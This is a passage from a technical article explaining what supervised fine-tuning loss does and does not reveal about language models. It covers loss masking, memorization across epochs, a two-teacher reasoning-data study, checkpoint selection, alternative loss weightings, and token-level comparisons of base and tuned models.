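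Improving the model lowers the loss far less than switching from web text to responses does. Minder also fine-tuned versions of the 135M model from different points in pretraining. Increasing the pretraining data 16-fold, from 10 tokens per parameter to 160, lowered the fine-tuning loss from 0.391 to 0.364 bits per byte, or 7%. Using the 268M model instead of the 135M one lowered it by 11%.

### Why responses are easier to predict

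Other language models wrote many of the responses in current fine-tuning datasets, and their writing is less varied than people's. In the earlier example, people split evenly between "blue" and "clear" after "The sky is", so the average loss on that word could not fall below 0.69 nats. If a chat model writes "blue" 95% of the time and "clear" the other 5%, the minimum is 0.20 nats. A predictor that matched the probabilities of both sources exactly would therefore still have a much lower loss on the chat model's text.

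In Nik Khah and Bahreini's study, SFT made stories up to 25% easier for a base model from another family to predict, which shows the same effect in real text.

The prompt also narrows what can follow. If a user asks for a corrected version of a paragraph, most of the response is a copy of text the model has just read. In general, seeing the prompt lowers the best possible loss on the response by the amount of information the two share. Web pages provide context too, but the model often has to predict the start of a page with no indication of its subject, whereas the prompt always gives some indication of what the response will be about.

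On multiple-choice data, a model can have a low loss per token even if it only guesses the answers. Suppose every response is one of four equally common letters followed by an end marker. A model that has learned only this format gives each letter a probability of 0.25, so its loss is 1.39 nats on the letter and almost zero on the end marker. The average is 0.69 nats per token, much lower than a pretraining loss of 2. Measured in bits per byte, the same model's loss is very high, at 2.0, because the letter is the only byte of text.

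### What the mask and the averaging do

The loss mask excludes the user's side of the conversation, which is usually harder to predict than the assistant's because the preceding text doesn't determine what the user will ask or how they will phrase it. Suppose a conversation consists of a 40-token question with an average loss of 2.5 nats per token and a 160-token response with an average loss of 0.6. The reported loss is 0.60 with the mask and 0.98 without it, although the model's predictions are the same.

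Template markers have the opposite effect. After a little training, the loss on them is close to zero, so software that includes them in the average reports a lower loss, especially if the responses are short.

The way the software averages the loss can matter just as much. Suppose a test set has two responses, one with 10 tokens and an average loss of 1.5, and one with 990 tokens and an average loss of 0.3. Averaged over all 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.31. If the software first averages within each response and then across the two, the loss is 0.90. Most reports leave out the averaging method. Long responses dominate an average over tokens, and those with written-out reasoning can be tens of thousands of tokens long.

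### Repeated data and memorization

Training loss can fall further when the model is trained on the same examples more than once. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs, or passes through the data. The loss curve looked like a staircase, with sudden drops from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the end of the second. If the loss covers only the choice of answer, the typical probability the model gave to the correct answer rose from about 0.45 to 0.61 and then to more than 0.82.

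Neural networks normally need many passes to learn what a particular example looks like, so Howard and Whitaker first suspected a bug in their software. Other developers then reported seeing the same staircase with different code, both when training all of a model's weights and when using LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small number of added weights.

To test whether the model was memorizing, Howard and Whitaker trained it for two epochs with the examples in the same order. In each epoch, they raised the learning rate over the first tenth of the examples and then gradually lowered it. During the second epoch, the training loss fell sharply on examples the model had first seen at a high learning rate, then rose again on those it had first seen at a low rate. Memorization would produce this pattern, since a higher learning rate lets each example change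 the model more. This pattern is hard to explain if the model was only getting better at science questions.

In Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, a companion piece, Whitaker ran a simpler check by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on programming instructions, using either 5,000 examples three times or 15,000 examples once. The sudden drops in loss appeared only when the examples repeated. But a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out memorization, because the default schedule in Hugging Face's software lowers the learning rate steadily throughout training, which can hide the drops.

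The held-out loss in these experiments often got worse during the later epochs. In one three-epoch run, it rose in the last epoch while the model kept getting better at ranking the answers to held-out questions. Howard and Whitaker attribute the rise to overconfidence.

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) measured memorization directly in models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. They gave each model 12 to 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 20 exactly. Memorization increased sharply in the first few epochs, often well before held-out perplexity or task performance was at its best. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss therefore doesn't prevent a model from memorizing its training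 data. Slack and Al Moubayed had more success when they decided when to stop based on how often sequences of four to six tokens matched the training text. These partial matches usually increased before the model could reproduce whole passages.

Fine-tuning data is often repeated. SmolLM3's developers repeated their SFT data four times, so a training loss from the end of that run would partly reflect memorization. Even a single epoch can contain repeats, such as the copied quiz questions and mathematics problems in Minder's mixture.

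### Two teachers, the same problems

In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether low fine-tuning loss is a sign of good training data. If it were, developers could choose data by checking which responses a model fits most closely. The study used solutions from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both open models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

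The researchers collected about 500,000 difficult mathematics problems and had both teachers solve them. They kept only solutions with the correct final answer and fewer than about 32,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned four base models separately on each teacher's solutions, with the same settings and nearly the same number of steps, and tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Average score, DeepSeek-R1 data | Average score, gpt-oss-120b data |
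| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 nats on the DeepSeek-R1 data and at about 0.6 on the gpt-oss data. In all four cases, the data with the higher loss produced the better student, by about 5 points for the Qwen models and 21 for Llama. The Qwen models did about equally well with either teacher on MATH500, the easiest benchmark, and their gaps came from competition problems.

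Li and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the gap. To see whether the students needed longer to learn from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, they trained two of the models for up to 4,500 steps. By then the scores had stopped improving, and the gap remained. They also tested whether students of DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions are longer, were reaching the length limit before giving an answer. Tripling the limit to 96,000 tokens raised the DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen2.5-7B from 49.5% to 54.9%, so the limit had been lowering its score. Even at the higher limit, it scored lower than the version trained on gpt-oss data.

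Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B already had a loss below 0.1 nats on about 55% of the tokens in DeepSeek-R1's solutions. After fine-tuning, that share rose to about 75%. Many tokens in written-out mathematics are easy to predict because they belong to copied expressions or routine arithmetic, such as the "5" in "3 + 2 = 5". If three quarters of the tokens have a loss below 0.1 and the average over all tokens is 0.25, the remaining quarter must average at least 0.7.

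Many of the expensive tokens were words that begin a new step or change the direction of the argument. Their average loss was similar for the two teachers:

| Teacher | Examples of high-loss words | Loss before SFT | Loss after SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | "Perhaps", "Another", "probably" | 3.54 | 1.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | "Thus", "indeed", "yields" | 4.08 | 1.78 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the overall loss is lower on DeepSeek-R1's solutions mostly because they contain a larger share of easy tokens, which pull down the average. As a rough calculation, if every other token had a loss of 0.05 nats, words like these would have to make up about 13% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens to produce an average loss of 0.25, and about 32% of gpt-oss's to produce 0.60. One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers chose the words from the tenth of tokens with the highest loss in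 each dataset, so the words' losses were bound to be high for both teachers.

The words also suggested that the teachers reason differently. To test this, Li and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, label each step in 100 solutions from each teacher. Its labels matched human experts' labels on 92.5% of 200 sampled steps. DeepSeek-R1 used about 260 steps per solution and gpt-oss about 113. A third of DeepSeek-R1's steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss's. DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Students showed the same patterns. On competition problems, the DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen3-8B was more likely to propose one idea after another, and it sometimes returned to approaches that had already failed.

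Two experiments support the view that much of this exploration was unhelpful as training data. In the first, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every solution and retrained the students. The students trained on gpt-oss solutions got noticeably worse, while those trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions barely changed and sometimes improved. In the second, the researchers filtered the DeepSeek-R1 solutions by the share of steps containing words like "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the smallest share raised its average from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training it on the half with the largest share lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the solutions instead made the students worse by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

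Excessive branching is probably only part of the explanation. Even the best filtered set closed just 2.2 points of the 5.3-point gap for Qwen3-8B.

### Does a good fit make good training data?

The same study suggests that better data can raise or lower the training loss. Switching from DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss raised the loss and improved the students. Filtering DeepSeek-R1's solutions also improved the students, but it probably lowered the loss, because it removed the solutions with the most branching words, which are among the hardest words to predict. Li and colleagues don't report the loss on the filtered data.

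Training on text that a base model finds hard to predict can also be harmful, as training on unfamiliar facts was in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. A model learns nothing useful from a dataset in which every response is "OK", where the loss soon falls to almost zero, or from one in which every response is a string of random letters, where the loss stays high. The value of the training depends on why the tokens are hard to predict, which an average loss doesn't show.

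The evidence for preferring a less predictable teacher is narrow. Li and colleagues compared two teachers, both of which write long solutions, and tested the students only on mathematics. The result may not hold for everyday requests, where responses contain much less routine calculation.

### How to read a reported fine-tuning loss

A published fine-tuning loss becomes much more informative with some additional measurements and details:

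1. **The base model's loss on the same response tokens.** The difference between this and the tuned model's loss is what SFT achieved. The first point on the training curve gives a rough estimate, because the software calculates the loss on the first batch before it changes the model. A base model that has never seen the template's markers may start with an unusually high loss, so it helps to score it on a plain-text version of the conversations as well.
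2. **The loss on held-out examples.** These need to be different from the training data in substance, not just in wording. The developers of *D24 v6*, a 757-million-parameter model, removed the GSM8K training problems from their SFT data. They warn that other parts of the training data may still contain paraphrases or similar problems.
3. **The loss from the first epoch.** During a first pass, the software scores each example before the model trains on it, so even the training loss is close to a held-out measurement. This stops being true from the second epoch on, or earlier if the mixture contains copies.
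4. **The mask, the averaging method and the units.** Without these, two developers can report very different losses for the same model and the same responses.

With those details fixed, the loss is a sensitive check on the training process. Minder fine-tuned the 135M model eight times with identical settings, and the held-out loss was 0.3669 bits per byte every time. In seven more runs with the data in a different order, it was 0.3668 or 0.3669. So a difference of even 0.001 between two runs of this recipe would suggest that something had changed, such as the data or the learning rate. In Marin's experiment, a slightly higher loss during SFT was one of the signs that the recipe was changing the model too little.

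Minder's 15 runs were less uniform in accuracy. Their ARC-Easy scores ranged from 39.8% to 41.6%, although their losses were practically identical.

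## Whether loss tracks answer quality during fine-tuning

Minder's 15 runs all stopped after the same amount of training. Other researchers have followed a single model through SFT and recorded both its held-out loss and the quality of its responses. In several studies, responses kept improving well after the held-out loss started to rise, so the last checkpoint before the rise was not the best one.

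### Two early observations

OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs. Held-out loss showed overfitting after the first epoch, but training for longer raised both reward-model scores and human ratings. The researchers therefore chose the final SFT models by reward-model score.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with only 1,000 training examples. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs and measured its perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Perplexity rose during training, and so did the quality of the model's responses, which ChatGPT graded for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6. Smaller LLaMA models and other mixtures of training data gave similar results.

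Some of that rise in quality may come from formatting, because the grading instructions reserved the top grade for responses that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Some of the rise in perplexity may also be harmless. Only 400 of the 1,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange, so the model was partly learning to write in a different style from the held-out Stack Exchange answers.

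Perplexity did not help the LIMA team choose checkpoints, so they picked them by hand using a development set of 50 prompts. They chose from between the fifth and tenth epochs rather than automatically taking the model that had trained the longest.

### How loss and quality can rise together

Each pass through the training data pushes the model's probability for the recorded token closer to 1, even where another word would work equally well. When held-out text uses the other word, this overconfidence produces a high loss, even though the model's first choice was fine.

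Suppose a held-out answer has 21 words, and the model chooses each word from two candidates. The first word decides whether the model answers the question ("The") or asks another one ("What"), and the held-out answer begins with "The". For each of the other 20 words, both candidates are acceptable, such as "big" and "large", and people use the more common one 70% of the time.

| Measure | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
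| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "The" as the first word | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the more common word elsewhere | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Loss on the first word, in nats | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Average loss on each other word | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Average loss over all 21 words | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Perplexity | 1.87 | 2.45 |

With greedy decoding, the early checkpoint produces another question and the later one produces an answer. The other 20 word choices stay the same because the more common word is the most probable one at both checkpoints. But the loss on each of those 20 words rises by 0.32 nats, or 6.4 in total, while the loss on the word that determines whether the model answers falls by only 0.81.

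### Training to near-zero loss

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, heavily overfitted four models by training them on just 2,000 passages of fiction for 20 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero. They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of 300 other passages, taken from Wikipedia, news and fiction, and had it continue each one with greedy decoding until the text was 256 tokens long. People compared each continuation with the original author's. The scores below are the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the model's continuation or found the two equally good.

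| Model | Perplexity before and after | Original model, greedy | Original model, random sampling | Hyperfitted model, greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 245 → 467 | 4.9 | 21.1 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 34 → 545 | 17.1 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 36 → 389 | 25.6 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 29 → 255 | 34.4 | Not tested | 52.4 |

TinyLlama's score rose from 4.9% to 34.4% while its perplexity on the 32-token openings nearly doubled. The larger models' perplexity on these openings rose about 9- to 16-fold.

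The original models score so badly partly because greedy decoding tends to make them repeat the same sentence over and over. Random sampling avoids much of this, so it is a fairer baseline. The gain for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model shrinks from 17 points to about 4 against this baseline, although TinyLlama still gains 13.

The ratings hardly changed when Carlsson and colleagues stopped the models from continuing any five-token sequence that appeared in the training data, so the models were not simply reciting that data.

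One test passage contained the words "press coverage of Manchester City". After "Manchester", the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%. The hyperfitted version gave them 92.8% and 2.0%. Both models would have written "United", but the loss on "City" rose from 1.56 to 3.91 nats.

Over-confidence explains the high perplexity but not the better writing, because with greedy decoding the text improves only if the most probable token changes. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, measured how often this happens in TinyLlama. After 60 epochs, the hyperfitted model's top token differed from the original model's at about 38% of steps. Two other measurements in the paper gave 39% and 43%. About one in eight of the hyperfitted model's choices had ranked below tenth in the original model.

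The share of held-out tokens that the model ranked first stayed fairly stable as perplexity climbed. Many of the model's top-ranked tokens had therefore changed, but it had not become much better or worse at predicting the next token in human-written text.

Li, Ding and colleagues also tested whether a simpler change would have the same effect as hyperfitting. They first lowered the original model's temperature, which sharpens its distribution, until its entropy matched the hyperfitted model's. The original still repeated itself far more, which was almost guaranteed because changing the temperature never changes which token is most probable. In a more informative second test, they took the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most and raised their scores by a fixed amount in every context. This made the output worse, so hyperfitting must promote different tokens in different contexts.

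The hyperfitting results are weak evidence about chat assistants. The experiments tested how well models continue passages, not how well they follow instructions, and used greedy decoding, with which base models perform worst. Ordinary SFT also seldom brings the training loss so close to zero.

### Counting the prompt in the loss

Another way to test whether loss tracks answer quality is to change what the training minimizes. If only a low loss on the responses mattered, removing the mask that excludes prompts from the loss should not improve the answers.

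Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* that training on prompts as well as responses often improves a model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on several datasets, with and without masking the prompts, and excluded template markers from the loss in both cases. On LIMA's data, the model that also trained on prompts had a higher loss on its training responses (1.45 nats, compared with 1.37) but a lower loss on responses from a different dataset (1.17, compared with 1.32), because it had overfitted less. It also had a slightly higher average score on 18 academic tasks (49.6, compared with 48.8). In this case, the model with the lower held-out loss scored better, even though its training loss was higher.

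However, the same two models scored almost equally on AlpacaEval, at 32.9 with prompts counted in the loss and 33.1 without. The fall of 0.15 nats in held-out loss therefore made no visible difference to how well the model answered open-ended requests. With some other datasets, counting the prompts raised AlpacaEval scores substantially, from 21.5 to 30.8 on one set of about 9,000 examples and from 4.4 to 9.8 on another. The benefit was largest for small datasets and for those with long prompts and short responses, where the usual mask leaves few tokens to learn from.

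Shi and colleagues also tried to prevent overfitting with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from changing its predictions too much. On LIMA's data, the penalty restored the academic average to the base model's 49.3. But it also cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 2.58 to 0.06, close to the base model's 0.01, so the model was almost as poor an assistant as it had been before fine-tuning.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave prompts and responses separate weights between 0 and 1 in the loss. They tried 35 combinations of weights on each pairing of five base models and three datasets, for a total of 525 tuned models. The usual mask, which weights prompts at 0 and responses at 1, never had the best average score across five benchmarks. The best combination beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms.

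The usual mask never came first in the 15 comparisons, but this is weak evidence against it. If all 35 combinations of weights were equally good, each would have about a 65% chance of never coming first. Picking the best of 35 also exaggerates its advantage, and the gain was under 5% in nine of the 15 cases. A few gains were probably too large to be luck, such as a rise from 53.2 to 64.0 for Mistral 7B on a cleaned version of the Alpaca data. But the best weights varied with the model, dataset and benchmark, so the study doesn't provide a single replacement for the usual mask.

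Its oddest finding is that models trained with loss on the prompts but not the responses often followed instructions better than their base models.

### Changing the penalty

Other researchers keep the mask but replace the logarithmic penalty. Ordinary SFT pushes up the log-probability of every response token with equal weight, including tokens that the model finds very unlikely. Some of those contain something the model needs to learn. Others are quirks of one particular response, and fitting them may do more harm than good. The alternatives below give each token a weight that depends on its current probability:

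| Objective | Weight at probability 0.01 | Weight at 0.50 | Weight at 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SFT (log-loss) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximize the probability itself | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Log-loss, ignoring tokens below 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| InfoSFT | 0.07 | 1.29 | 0 |

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary SFT with training that maximizes the probability itself, rather than its logarithm, and with training that ignores unlikely tokens. The results depended on how much the base model already knew about the task. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and it averaged 22.7 across five math tests after ordinary SFT, 36.5 after training to maximize probability, and 38.2 after training that ignored unlikely tokens. On medical questions, ordinary SFT and maximizing probability did about equally well. On puzzles made of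 letters drawn with keyboard characters, which were new to the base models, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35% after ordinary SFT and none after training to maximize probability.

On AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction following, ordinary SFT did better with a base model of 3 billion parameters, but maximizing probability did better with one of 14 billion. This fits the same explanation, since a larger model is more likely to be right when it gives a token low probability.

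InfoSFT gives the most weight to tokens of middling probability and none to those the model already predicts confidently. Its formula, for a token with probability q, is:

weight = q × [ln(0.93 / 0.07) − ln(q / (1 − q))], or zero if this is negative

In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100,000 mathematics solutions and compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with their own method, also called InfoSFT. Models trained with ordinary SFT fitted the training data best, meaning they most often ranked the solution's actual next token first. But as in the two-teacher study, the models with the closer fit did worse on new problems. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.8 before fine-tuning, 53.4 after ordinary SFT and 69.7 after InfoSFT.

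Whether the better model also fits its training data better depends on how researchers measure fit. In Li, Qiu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, it did when fit was measured by average probability, because maximizing probability gave the training tokens a higher average than ordinary SFT did. A model can have a higher average even if it ranks the recorded token first less often. Suppose one model ranks that token first 80% of the time, giving it a probability of 0.7 when it does and 0.1 when it doesn't. The average is 0.58. A more confident model might rank it first only 78% of the time but give it 0.95 when it does and 0.01 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.74.

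A model's confidence also affects its test scores. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that a method equivalent to maximizing probability made models nearly deterministic, so random sampling was less likely to pick a bad token. The method beat ordinary SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with random sampling, but with greedy decoding, which removes the randomness, ordinary SFT scored higher on MATH500 (61.6 to 59.2). Some of the benefit reported for such methods may therefore come from sharper distributions rather than better mathematics.

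Ordinary SFT has a clear advantage when the responses follow an unfamiliar format. In another experiment, the training responses contained long reasoning between special markers that the base model had assigned very low probability. On a set of competition problems, the model scored 43.7 before training, 52.4 after two epochs of ordinary SFT and 47.5 after InfoSFT. InfoSFT gave the markers so little weight that the model never learned to use them. It could cause the same problem when a base model is learning a chat template.

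### When held-out loss is still a good guide

A falling held-out loss is usually a good sign. During the first epoch, a model has had little chance to become over-confident about particular examples, so a fall generally means it is getting better at predicting responses it hasn't seen. The loss is also a reasonable way to compare two runs that use the same data, mask and objective, as long as neither has started to overfit.

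Loss is the most reliable measure of answer quality when a prompt has only one acceptable response, such as a date or a name copied from a document. The probability of the recorded response is then close to the probability that the model is right. For an essay or advice, thousands of responses would be acceptable, and the loss measures how closely the model matches one of them.

A rising held-out loss may reflect harmless over-confidence, or real damage of the kind Gekhman and colleagues found after 50 epochs on unfamiliar facts. One way to distinguish them is to check whether the model still ranks the held-out tokens first as often as before. Another is to raise the temperature to the value that minimizes held-out loss, which corrects for over-confidence without changing which token the model ranks first. In the 21-word example, a temperature of about 3.5 lowers the later checkpoint's probabilities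 from 0.95 back to 0.70 and from 0.90 to 0.65. Its average loss falls from 0.90 to 0.60 nats, slightly below the early checkpoint's 0.63. If the loss stays high after this correction, it probably rose mainly because the model got worse at predicting responses.

### How developers choose a checkpoint

A rise in loss can accompany either better or worse answers, so developers often choose checkpoints by generating responses and scoring them. The InstructGPT and LIMA teams did this, as did Yano and colleagues more recently.

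Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, automated the search for fine-tuning settings with a 7-billion-parameter judge model trained on 300,000 comparisons made by GPT-3.5. For each of five base models, the judge chose among 80 combinations of learning rate, optimizer, schedule and number of epochs. Human experts then compared the winning models with models tuned on the same data using Alpaca's default settings. On average, they preferred the winning model's response in 80 of 170 comparisons and the default model's in 25, and called the rest ties.

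The judge did this even though it agreed with human verdicts only 59% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Individual errors matter less when a choice rests on many comparisons. The default was three epochs, but the judge selected five, the maximum available, for at least three of the base models, so even longer training might have been better. Wang and colleagues compared the selected settings with the defaults, not with the lowest-loss settings, so the result doesn't show how much worse a choice based on loss would have been.

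Small test sets limit all of these methods. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so reading 50 responses can reveal a bad checkpoint but can't separate two good ones. It takes about 400 prompts for a true win rate of 55% to be two standard errors above an even split. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also favors those that did well on the test prompts by chance, or that benefit from the judge's bias toward long responses. Developers therefore need a fresh set of prompts, and preferably a different judge, to measure how good the chosen model is.

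## Base and tuned models compared token by token

Developers choose checkpoints using scores for whole responses, which do not show which words fine-tuning changed. Researchers therefore compare which token a base model and its tuned version would each write next at every point in the same answer. In chat answers, the two models' first choices match more than three quarters of the time. However, this method makes the models look more alike than they are, and a single changed token can decide what the rest of an answer is about. The high match rate therefore does not show that tuning changes little besides style, as some researchers have concluded.

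### How the comparison works

Lin and colleagues introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. The tuned model answers a prompt with greedy decoding.
2. The base model receives the same prompt and the answer up to a certain point, and gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. The researchers look up where the token that the tuned model actually chose stands in the base model's ranking.
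4. They repeat this for every token, always using the tuned model's text, even where the base model would have written something else.

A position is unshifted if the base model ranks the tuned model's chosen token first, marginal if it ranks that token second or third, and shifted if it ranks it fourth or lower. At a shifted position, the base model would have been unlikely to write that token.

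The tuned model receives the prompt in its usual chat template, while the base model receives it as plain text with the headings "Query" and "Answer". The second heading strongly signals that an answer comes next. If the base model were given only the question, its predictions would probably differ from the tuned model's more often, especially at the start of the response.

### Results for chat models

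Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were the base model's first choice (unshifted), 14.5% were its second or third choice (marginal), and 7.8% ranked lower (shifted). At those rates, a 300-token answer has about 233 unshifted tokens, 44 marginal and 23 shifted.

The researchers also compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and found that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted in each. Llama 2 Chat was tuned with both SFT and reinforcement learning, but the other two tuned models, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, were tuned with SFT alone. The small share is therefore not limited to models tuned with reinforcement learning.

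The same words, including "However", "Here", "To" and "cannot", were often shifted in all three pairs. Many of the others were greetings, apologies or list introductions. "Remember" was also common, usually at the start of a closing reminder. Refusal words may be overrepresented because 200 of the 1,000 prompts were harmful requests meant to test safety.

Shifts were most common early in the answer. After about five tokens, the chat model's chosen token ranked, on average, better than fifth among the base model's predictions. The base model's probability for the chosen token kept rising and came close to 1 toward the end of long answers.

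This pattern has two possible causes. Tuning may matter most at the start of an answer, where the tone and structure are set. But as the answer continues, the base model also has more of the tuned model's text to predict from. Given a friendly opening and the first two items of a numbered list, it can easily predict a third item in the same style. Some of the decline would therefore appear even if tuning had changed the model equally at every point.

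### One answer in detail

One of Lin and colleagues' examples is the question "Who created the Superman cartoon character?" Llama 2 Chat begins with "Thank you for asking!", repeats the question as a statement, and names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster.

Tuning typically makes words like "Thank" more likely. Once "Thank" is there, "you" is an obvious continuation. After a greeting that thanks someone for a question, the text is likely to continue with a reply and unlikely to continue with another quiz question. In a similar example, the researchers note that the base model can write the answer fluently if it is given only "Thank you for asking! The".

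The next few words mostly repeat the question. The names that follow have to come from what the model learned in pretraining or tuning, but only the first is hard to predict. After "Jerry Siegel and", a model that has learned about the subject assigns a high probability to "Joe Shuster".

After 27 tokens, the answer has reached "two American comic book", and the models disagree about the next word:

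| Next token | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "writers" | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| "artists" | 13.2% | 48.4% |
| "cre" (as in "creators") | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| "authors" | 6.0% | 2.8% |

The tuned model chooses "artists", which the base model ranks third, so the position is classed as marginal. The choice makes almost no difference, because the tuned model goes on to write "artists and writers". Changing "Thank" to the start of a new question would make a much larger difference, yet both positions have equal weight in the average.

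The example also shows why we should expect high agreement. Of the first 27 tokens, five only complete a word already begun, such as the "man" in "Superman", and four more repeat the main words of the question. Almost any two competent language models would agree on these. A useful baseline would be how often two separately pretrained models agree on the same text.

### Models trained for reasoning

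*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to SFT and to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that favors responses scoring above the average for the same prompt. The researchers turned programming problems into word problems with everyday settings. The SFT examples included step-by-step solutions based on the output of working programs, while GRPO rewarded only correct final answers.

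| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT and reinforcement learning for chat (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT for reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO for reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

In a 300-token answer, SFT would shift about 16 tokens and GRPO fewer than one. GRPO probably shifts fewer because it trains the model on its own responses, which consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigned high probability. SFT trains the model on text from another source, including that source's word choices.

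The number of shifted tokens was a poor predictor of how much the models improved. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average on general reasoning tests by 3.6 points, and SFT raised it by 1.5. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, SFT raised the average by 3.6 points and GRPO by 2.6.

Many of the words that shifted after SFT came from the phrasing of the problems, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". After GRPO, more of the shifted words had to do with calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "operation". Zhang and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the models much of the surface style of the data, while GRPO changed how they calculate. A list of words is weak evidence for this, since "count" can appear in a sentence that restates the problem as well as in one that solves it. The starting models had also already been through post-training, so these figures do not show what SFT does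 to a raw base model.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned two copies of a true base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one with SFT on another model's correct solutions to mathematics problems, and the other with GRPO on the final answers alone. SFT shifted 390 tokens on a reasoning question and 158 on a question that needed no extended reasoning. GRPO shifted only a few on either question.

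| Test | Base model | After SFT | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics, but SFT on mathematics alone made it much worse at following checkable instructions. The wider spread of shifted tokens is consistent with this decline but does not prove that those tokens caused it.

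The tokens that GRPO shifted included "But" and "So". In a mathematical solution, "But" may be where the model starts to correct a mistake, though in a chat answer both words would look like matters of style.

### Where the shifts fall in longer answers

Ranks don't show how far the probabilities moved, so Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared whole next-token distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the mean of two KL divergences, each measured from one model's distribution to the average of both. It is zero when the models agree exactly and at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. At "two American comic book" in the Superman answer, it is about 0.10, around the level the researchers treat as high.

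One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, as the models worked on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. One version used SimpleRL, which limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and the other used DAPO, which allows larger changes. The divergence between the tuned and base models' next-token probabilities was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. A version trained with SFT on 42,000 examples of written-out reasoning diverged strongly from the base model at many more positions.

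Divergence depended less on a token's position after SFT than it had in Lin and colleagues' chat models. With reinforcement learning, the average divergence was highest at the start of the answer, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. After SFT, the average was also highest near the start but stayed elevated throughout. In individual answers, large shifts appeared at scattered points.

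Answers with written-out reasoning vary so much in length that the 500th token may be near the end of one answer and near the start of another. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) therefore divides each answer into 100 equal parts before averaging the shifts, and Meng and colleagues also measure position as a fraction of the answer's length.

### Do few shifted tokens mean that only style changed?

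Lin and colleagues take their results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which the LIMA team proposed. It holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that tuning only selects the format in which they appear. The token comparison supports part of this. In one of their examples, the correct answer was "Chihuahua", and the base model ranked it first when given the tuned model's opening words. The base model had evidently learned the fact in pretraining, even if it would not have produced it on its own.

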